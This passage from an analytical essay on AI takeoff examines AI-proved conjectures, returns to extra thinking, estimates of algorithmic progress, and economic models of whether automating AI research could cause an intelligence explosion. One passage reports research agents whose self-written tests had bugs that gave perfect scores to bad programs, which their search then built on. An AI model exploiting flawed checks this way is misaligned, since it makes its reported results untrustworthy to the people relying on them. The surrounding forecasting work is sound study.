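The next month OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and these took far less search. Most came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 for each result. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so more than nine in ten produced nothing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, most of the money went on failed attempts, and the total cost was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is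 still cheap by the standards of research.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem, was missing from the list. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran an unreleased Anthropic model on the conjecture inside PSI's own research system. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system completed a proof on the third day of the run, that Lean verified it, and that the system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. The proof builds on earlier ideas from several mathematicians.

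Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was surprised that OpenAI's October results didn't include his conjecture, because he thought the company must have tried it. If it had, PSI's days of search may have succeeded where OpenAI's few hours failed. This comparison is suggestive but far from controlled, because PSI also had a different model and its own research system, and Aaronson doesn't know how much the system contributed.

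Another result is credited to better guidance. The quantum information researcher Henry Yuen had left a problem open in 2016 and hoped to return to it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls trying GPT-5.5 on it without getting very far. About a month later, OpenAI sent him a proof. He could have kept running GPT-5.5, but if each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, a better model was worth more than all the attempts he could afford.

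The largest of these proofs is the hardest to interpret. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) reasonably complains that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing power it took. Without that figure, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the proof came mainly from a huge search or from a model with much better judgment.

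All these cases have an excellent checker. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed. By the reasoning in the table of attempts, Lean's error rate is low enough that a search can go on almost indefinitely without accepting many wrong answers along with the right one. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but that takes far less time than reading 17 million lines. For some results, even the proof is quick to check. When Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, mathematicians verified the answer overnight, according to Fortune (2026).

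Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But some tests take far more compute than others. Lean can check a proof on an ordinary computer, whereas testing a new way to train AI may require training a model.

### When thinking longer does little

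*Humanity's First Exam* uses questions far easier than open conjectures, and its results show that extra thinking helps some abilities far more than others. Each question has four versions, and a model answers each version four times. On the strictest score, the model gets credit for a question only if all 16 answers are correct.

Kelly and colleagues ran the models at several levels of thinking effort. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score on mathematics and step-by-step procedures rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On questions about what was in a picture, it rose from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of perception, mostly miscounting objects or misjudging positions and directions.

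A likely reason is that reasoning starts from the model's initial reading of the picture. If it counts four keys on a ring that holds five, longer thinking will still start from the wrong count. Repeated attempts won't help much either if they all misread the picture in the same way. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version but rarely failed on the other three. More compute at run time can't make up for this kind of weakness, which has to be fixed through training or with a tool that lets the model examine the picture again.

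Even where thinking helps, the first small amount may produce most of the gain. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no thinking and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort produced 78% of that improvement. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting, but GPT-6.2 Astra did worse at low effort, by about 18 points or slightly more.

Newer models also scored higher with less thinking. At the highest effort tested, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 382 thinking tokens per question and scored 83.4%, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, used 204 and scored 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 4,665 tokens and 49.7% in version 5.1 to 2,951 tokens and 73.7% in version 5.2. On these questions, at least a third of the older models' thinking was waste that better algorithms could remove.

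## How fast does the computation needed for a given ability fall, and why?

On easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor while using about half as many thinking tokens. Savings like this add up, and estimates of how much better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. A twofold reduction would have the same effect as doubling the chip supply once a year. A 60-fold reduction would be equivalent to about six doublings a year, and costly search could then hardly slow a takeoff.

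Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Developers care about the training compute needed for a fixed ability, such as the FLOP needed to make a model that scores 75% on a science test. Users care about the inference price of a fixed ability, such as what they pay to have any model score 75% on that test. Someone who wants the best score anyone has reached, as soon as it is possible, pays for the newest ability. Training compute and inference prices for fixed abilities have fallen steeply, while the newest abilities have become more expensive.

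### What the same answer costs

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later. They also report that in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. This 750-fold fall is much larger than the roughly 47-fold fall that the average rate would give over 18 months.

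Epoch AI earlier estimated a fall of ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. That estimate used the price per token, which makes recent progress look too fast because reasoning models cost less per token but write many more tokens.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a test. Among models that offered the best value when they came out, between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and nearly twelvefold on practice papers for the AIME mathematics competition. It fell almost fivefold on a test of software repair, but there were so few models that the data are compatible with no fall.

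Prices can fall because of better methods, cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers can't charge much above cost. Prices for open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing that by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves a little over threefold a year from better methods.

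Even that applies only to the best-value models. When the analysis included every open-weight model in its GPQA Diamond data, the hardware-adjusted estimate dropped to 0.85, which indicates no improvement in methods, though the margin of error is wide.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) also found a much slower fall. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with their test scores, and estimated that prices at constant quality roughly halved each year. Much of the gap between twofold and 13-fold is probably due to the choice of models, since Zhu's index covers the market broadly and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score. The choice of tests matters too. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly price change shifted by a factor of about 1.6. Zhu also found that the price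 per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

### Why the newest abilities cost more

The cost of running the best available model on a test rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. This cost can rise even while prices fall. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement in the score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on a set of abstract puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on inference.

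These rising costs seem to be above the minimum that intelligence requires. The highest scores on GPQA Diamond had been the most expensive to reach, but their price also fell the fastest, by about 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest scores. Developers seem to first reach an ability with whatever computation it takes, then find that they didn't need most of it. Prices don't show whether developers could have skipped the expensive stage, because the later, cheaper models may have learned from the expensive ones.

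### Training compute for a fixed ability

The best-known estimate for training comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They collected hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a statistical model of how well each one predicted text, given its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year and about a 22,000-fold fall over the whole period.

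In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay that explains effective compute, Ho reviewed this and other estimates and sharply criticized his own work. The statistical model assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the paper, calculated that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

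A reader of Steven Byrnes's post on language-model progress found that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families that got the same score on a common-sense test. Someone who happened to study only these models would conclude that methods had been getting worse. Byrnes suspected that Gopher had better data, including four million books.

A simpler method is to choose a narrow band of ability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, did this in December 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its estimates of the yearly fall in compute ranged from 16-fold to 60-fold. "Catch-up" means reaching an ability that another model already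 has.

With only a few models on each line, one model trained with more compute than it needed can badly skew the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute, probably because Grok 4 used more than it needed. Treating that fivefold saving as one month's progress would imply savings of 244 million-fold a year. The MIRI team replied to this objection that bands of ability without the suspect models still showed savings of 16-fold to 26-fold a year. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt the 60-fold estimate, but not to lower it to threefold.

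Ho's best guess is now that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This estimate covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that the 2024 paper left out. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A direct comparison of two models gives a lower figure of twofold to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

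A tenfold fall each year also seems hard to reconcile with the models themselves. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. But their designs have a lot in common, and nobody can point to enough new ideas to explain a millionfold gain.

### One good idea and a lot of chips

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the missing ideas by experiment. They built a small language model with modern methods. In tests called ablations, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. The components included the methods for tracking word order, keeping the model's internal numbers in a sensible range, and adjusting its weights.

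No single component made as much as a twofold difference, and the savings overlapped. If every improvement had worked independently, including the change of basic design from the LSTM to the Transformer, the modern model would have needed 21.7 times less compute than the old one, but it needed only 7.9 times less. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes the team didn't test still left the total reduction well under 100-fold, whereas the 2024 paper had found 22,000-fold.

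The researchers then looked at whether the savings grew with scale. The LSTM was the standard design for language models until about 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes and plotted their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They subtracted 1.9 from every result, because some of the uncertainty in text is irreducible and no model could predict it away. What was left fell like this as training compute C increased:

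Transformer: loss above the minimum ∝ C^−0.093

LSTM: loss above the minimum ∝ C^−0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage keeps growing. To match a Transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio between the two therefore grows as C^0.39, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments it grew from 7.9-fold at around 10^15 FLOP to 29-fold at around 3 × 10^16. (The first version of the paper had 6.3-fold and 26-fold.)

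Developers in 2023 were using around 10^22 FLOP, so the researchers extended the lines that far and added the other improvements:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

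The change in the second row also matters more at large scale. From 2020, developers followed a rule that made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and DeepMind researchers corrected the rule in 2022. The mistake made little difference to small models, and the researchers needed a series of very large training runs to find it.

If this account is right, most of the measured progress since 2017 came from using more compute with the Transformer, which already existed. Even if developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, each new model would have looked more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger Transformers with one later improvement gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage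 over ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who treats the 63% as the speed of invention and then adds the growth in compute therefore counts that growth twice.

The weak point is the extrapolation, which extends more than five orders of magnitude beyond the largest of the final experiments. Those experiments took three days on eight chips. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic. The first version of the paper implied a total saving of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold in an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, and their revised text gives 3,360-fold. Some of the difference comes from choosing a different amount of compute, but the result is also very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. If that gap is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the measurements at 10^16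 FLOP are exactly right.

The LSTMs may also have done badly because nobody has spent years learning how to train large ones. The researchers mention a similar case, in which an older procedure for adjusting weights seemed much worse than the modern one until someone found the right settings for it.

The finding that scale matters seems fairly solid, because the gap widened within the tested range. The 3,360 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

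### Better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, instead attributes most algorithmic progress to better training data. Developers used to train models on almost any text they could collect from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write more, and have other models generate text that targets the skills they want. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had over a billion dollars in revenue by August 2025. AI companies probably wouldn't spend that much if the data didn't improve their models.

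Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better data with the gains from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 data with 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times more compute, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one had the same effect as using 3.7 times more compute.

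Using both together was worth about 15 times more compute, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44 times you get by multiplying their separate gains of 12 and 3.7. Savings overlapped in the LSTM experiments too, where the product of the individual gains was almost three times the actual combined gain. People who explain very fast progress by adding up lists of improvements will probably overstate the total gain in the same way.

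Differences in starting point and measurement help explain why Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with most of the progress while Patel and Han credit data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the biggest idea came before their first year. They also scored their models on tests, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a fixed body of text, and better training data doesn't help much with that. The choice of test can matter too. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on a collection that added scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions to ordinary web pages did worse than models trained on the 2019 data, probably because the tests were mostly in everyday English.

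Better data may matter less at the scale of leading models. Junk in the training text harms a small model, which has little capacity, while a large model can absorb some junk and still benefit from the extra text. Patel and Han also think that their experiment understates the value of the recipes, which may have mainly helped by stopping very large training runs from breaking down. A change that lets a developer use 100,000 chips at once doesn't reduce the computation needed in a test on a few chips.

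Better data also can't keep providing gains in the same way forever. Most of the datasets Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl, and removing parts of a fixed body of text can improve it only so much. Text written by models might get around this limit, but Patel and Han didn't test that.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly into either account. It is a new method, and Millidge considers it one of several signs that real algorithmic progress has sped up. But Millidge also points out that it started to work on language models partly because better data had made the models good enough for some of their attempts to be rewarded.

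### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, checks his view of language models (LLMs) against the nanochat project. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip per hour. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train nanochat in three hours on eight chips for $73. Nanochat does as well as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell roughly 600-fold, or by half every nine months.

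Byrnes suggests that it might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| All four multiplied together | 600 | 2.5 |

Only the total and the hardware figure come from records. Byrnes chose the other three figures to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, and he says he didn't check them in detail. Still, the total limits how large their combined effect can be. Without the hardware gain, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. If learning algorithms alone had improved threefold a year, they would have made GPT-2 about 2,200 times cheaper.

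GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from much more carefully filtered educational text. This is why Byrnes gives data the largest share, and it fits reasonably well with Patel and Han's twelvefold gain over almost the same years.

The gains in the third row, from software that makes fuller use of the chips, can't keep growing, because no chip can be used beyond 100% of its capacity. A reader of Byrnes's post collected figures showing that large training runs used about 30% of their chips' theoretical capacity in 2019 and about 40% in 2024. Engineers had to work hard for that increase because larger clusters are harder to keep busy.

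Byrnes thinks that such work has inflated some estimates from inside the industry, including Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend time waiting for one another. If its engineers then get the figure back to 60%, this looks inside the company like a 1.5-fold improvement in methods. But anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% use would be counting the same computation twice. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, admits that it feels odd to correct Amodei, who has trained many.

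Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to model size, learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or around 30% a year. One reader objected that he relied on tests of a handful of the more than 40 changes the field had produced, and that a single newer procedure for adjusting weights gave about a twofold improvement. One of the researchers behind the LSTM experiments replied that the team had set out to explain progress only up to 2023, and that several important changes on the reader's list came later.

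### How much of the saving was waste?

The clearest evidence of algorithmic waste comes from comparisons at a fixed, small scale, where neither extra chips nor a larger model can take the credit:

| Comparison | Period | Saving from better methods and data | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^15 FLOP | 2012–2023 | about 16-fold (without data) | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | about 15-fold | 1.6-fold |
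| Nanochat and GPT-2, without the hardware | 2019–2026 | about 100-fold | 1.9-fold |

(The 16 is the measured 7.9 multiplied by two, for a technique that uses only part of the model for each token and that the team didn't test itself.)

The rates in the table are far below the tenfold a year that Ho considers most likely. They probably understate recent progress, because they leave out most of what has happened since developers began to train models to reason. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the first reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute, though they needed more inference. The table also suggests that new ideas in pre-training have reduced the compute needed for a given ability about as fast as chips have improved, or somewhat faster.

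Larger scale accounts for much more, if the extrapolation holds. The ideas that cut the compute needed 16-fold at 10^15 FLOP cut it 3,360-fold at 2023 scale, a reduction about 210 times as large. In one sense the compute saved was also waste, because a developer who trained a huge LSTM would have wasted nearly all of the compute, but nobody had a huge LSTM to improve. The saving appeared only as developers bought more chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply would have had to do without it. In the takeoff formula, part of a, the yearly gain from better methods, would therefore depend on c, the growth in computing power. This matters as much for AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips as for human ones.

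Some of the rest of the apparent saving is compute that was spent training another model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the model it learned from, and took 3% of the compute to train. DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of the compute that BERT needed alone. But in a table that lists each model's training compute separately, DistilBERT looks like a saving of more than thirtyfold. Estimates of catch-up progress are especially likely to leave out the earlier model's compute, since a model that matches an older one has often learned from a better one. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

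Byrnes thinks that distillation also explains most of the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to run a model of a given quality. One reader objected that distillation is a single invention and should have produced a single improvement. Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils Anthropic's Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob later distils the better Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. Bob's model could do as well as Alice's at less than half the size, although neither has improved the method. On this account, the computation needed to run a model of a given quality keeps falling as long as somebody keeps building better large models, and would stop falling soon after they stopped. This is amortisation, and it benefits users greatly, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to build the next large model.

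Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the total fall. The tenfold and faster falls in the price of existing abilities look more like a rapid removal of waste than anything else in the record, but they also depend most on larger models having come first.

Byrnes also thinks language models support the view that researchers who take up a particular machine learning approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows, given their data and hardware. The opposing view is that every approach has a large stock of possible improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. The first view helps his argument that a brain-like algorithm could go from its first impressive result to superintelligence with little further research, though he doesn't consider the analogy with language models strong evidence.

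The record on learning algorithms alone mostly supports him, because a gain of less than tenfold in about seven years is small for a field that attracted so many researchers and so much money. The record on data supports him less, because gains of about the same size took years of work, although he expects a brain-like algorithm not to depend on training data in this way. His conclusion also counts against a fast takeoff from steady improvements to present methods. If language models are already fairly close to the best that their approach allows, a very large reduction in compute would have to come from a different approach. Language modelling made one such change between 2012 and 2023, from the LSTM to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change cut the compute needed about 77-fold at the scale of training in 2017, and that the reduction grew as developers used more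 chips.

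## Is AI research itself a search that more researchers cannot speed up?

Researchers had to invent the Transformer before anyone could scale it up. For takeoff to be fast on a fixed stock of chips, AI systems would have to make discoveries like that much more often than people have. The main reason to expect this is that there could be so many AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one set of research tasks, AI agents wrote about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours. If agents that use this many tokens become as good as experts, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

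Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, though, and these 20 million would already be using every chip in the estimate.

### Trial and error with slow trials

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research agent from Meta that uses explicit search. The agent keeps a collection of candidate programs and their scores. It picks one of the better programs, or two to combine, and a language model changes the code, runs it on a chip and submits the result. A separate test scores the new program, and the agent adds it to the collection.

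The trials are slow because each one may involve training a model. On demanding tasks, an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day. At 20 a day, it would need about 725 years to make the 5.3 million attempts that went into training DeepSeek-R1.

Better judgment makes many of these trials unnecessary. The Meta team tested AIRA2 on 30 past machine-learning competitions and measured the share of human entries it beat. With Google's Gemini 3.0 and eight chips, AIRA2 took 24 hours to reach 71.8%. With Gemini 3.1, it reached 71.7% in three hours. Planning can also reduce the number of trials. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), an agent that thought about which directions to pursue made 112 attempts across six tasks and did as well as or better than a rival that made 158 with the same token budget.

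The search also needs a reliable score. When AIRA2's agents measured their own success, they made no progress between 24 and 72 hours. Some of their tests had bugs that gave a perfect score to a bad program, and the search then built on that program. With a fixed test that the agents couldn't see, the result rose from 71.8% to 76.0% over the same period.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms in much the same way. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best versions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the time to train language models by 1%. That is worth a lot of money to Google, but halving the training time would take 69 such cuts. Later experiments with systems of this kind also use few trials compared with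 model training. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents, including OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and allows each 100 steps per run.

Running research agents for longer doesn't necessarily help. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents made most of their gains early and usually stopped improving after about nine hours, then used more of their computation on retries, debugging and near-copies of earlier experiments. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) likewise found that a more capable research system got better results on average, but used more resources and still plateaued.

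AI may also speed up only part of the work. If a training run has two stages that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the whole run still takes slightly more than half as much compute as before. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect such uneven progress to produce growth spurts that end when the neglected stage takes up most of the compute. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

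### When self-improvement accelerates

If AI can do all the research, whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers.

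If the second doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. The third then takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month, and the doublings keep getting faster. But if the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The third then takes 18 papers, which four researchers finish in four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

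The standard economic model has the same dividing line:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ, which economists call the stepping-on-toes parameter, measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that when λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

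Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software doubles research effort, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ ÷ β is called the returns to research effort, and growth speeds up as software improves only if r is above 1. In the example, r is about 1.7 if the second doubling takes three papers and about 0.6 if it takes six.

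Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges are wide, and two of the three extend below 1. Eth and Davidson collected estimates ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements these figures leave out, they gave a best guess of about 1 to 4.

In the averages behind the 1.2 to 1.9 range, λ is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. It should make progress less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. One possible explanation is that researchers also had more and more compute over the same period, and its effect is included in the estimated effect of adding researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make the estimates of r too high for a world in which the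 number of chips is fixed.

Eth and Davidson halve both ends of their range for this reason, to between 0.5 and 2. Halving the three central estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, would put them all below 1. So the case for acceleration depends heavily on how much researchers can do without more chips.

The model may also be too pessimistic. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that it describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter, and would presumably do so whenever that brought faster progress than running more copies.

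Today's AI does only part of the research, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it doesn't yet speed up progress enough to cause a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, as they assume, a self-sustaining acceleration requires each point to make AI research about 15% more productive, so that a doubling of efficiency roughly doubles research effort. Engineers' reports suggest about 9%, which would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold. But the productivity gain per point has been rising, and if r were 1.5, the threshold would be only about 10%.

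### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists often use a CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") to describe how far one input can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies it to AI research:

speed of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, with both set to 1 at today's levels. α is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is negative, progress needs some of both. As L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and with equal weights the speed of progress approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress at most 32 times faster than today's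 rate.

| ρ | Speed with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| −0.05 | 8.8 | 59 | about 1 million |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |

A small change in ρ raises the ceiling from 32 to a million but has little effect on what the first hundredfold increase in researchers achieves. Compute could therefore be a severe bottleneck late in a takeoff even if it did little to slow the start.

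The ceiling also limits only speed. Researchers working 32 times as fast could still make a lot of progress, but if ideas keep getting harder to find and the speed can't rise further, that progress will eventually slow.

Epoch AI researchers have based their argument on a study of American manufacturing, in which ρ is about −0.4. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI research to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. He finds a limit below 10 times implausible, because a huge number of excellent researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and improve every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such opportunities. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, though this is a judgment based on conversations with AI researchers.

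Davidson treats the choice of equal weights as less important, but it greatly affects the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that means compute should have a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figures with data from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more compute per researcher. If it needs both in fixed proportions, that ratio should hardly change.

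Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). A value of 2 means that when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, the company uses 2% more compute per researcher. The speed of progress has a ceiling when σ is below 1.

They estimated σ at 2.58 using raw compute. At that value, compute and researchers are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion if the returns to research were high enough. But an experiment that was large in 2016 is tiny beside today's leading models, so they also counted how many experiments each company could run at the size of its largest models. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

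The answers differ because compute became much cheaper per FLOP, but the largest models grew so fast that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the true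 ratio stayed constant.

### Do useful experiments have to keep growing?

Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and that chips matter only because experiments run on them. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. AI labour also doubles, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Neither input is then fixed, so the CES ceiling disappears whatever the value of ρ, and the threshold for acceleration is again r = 1.

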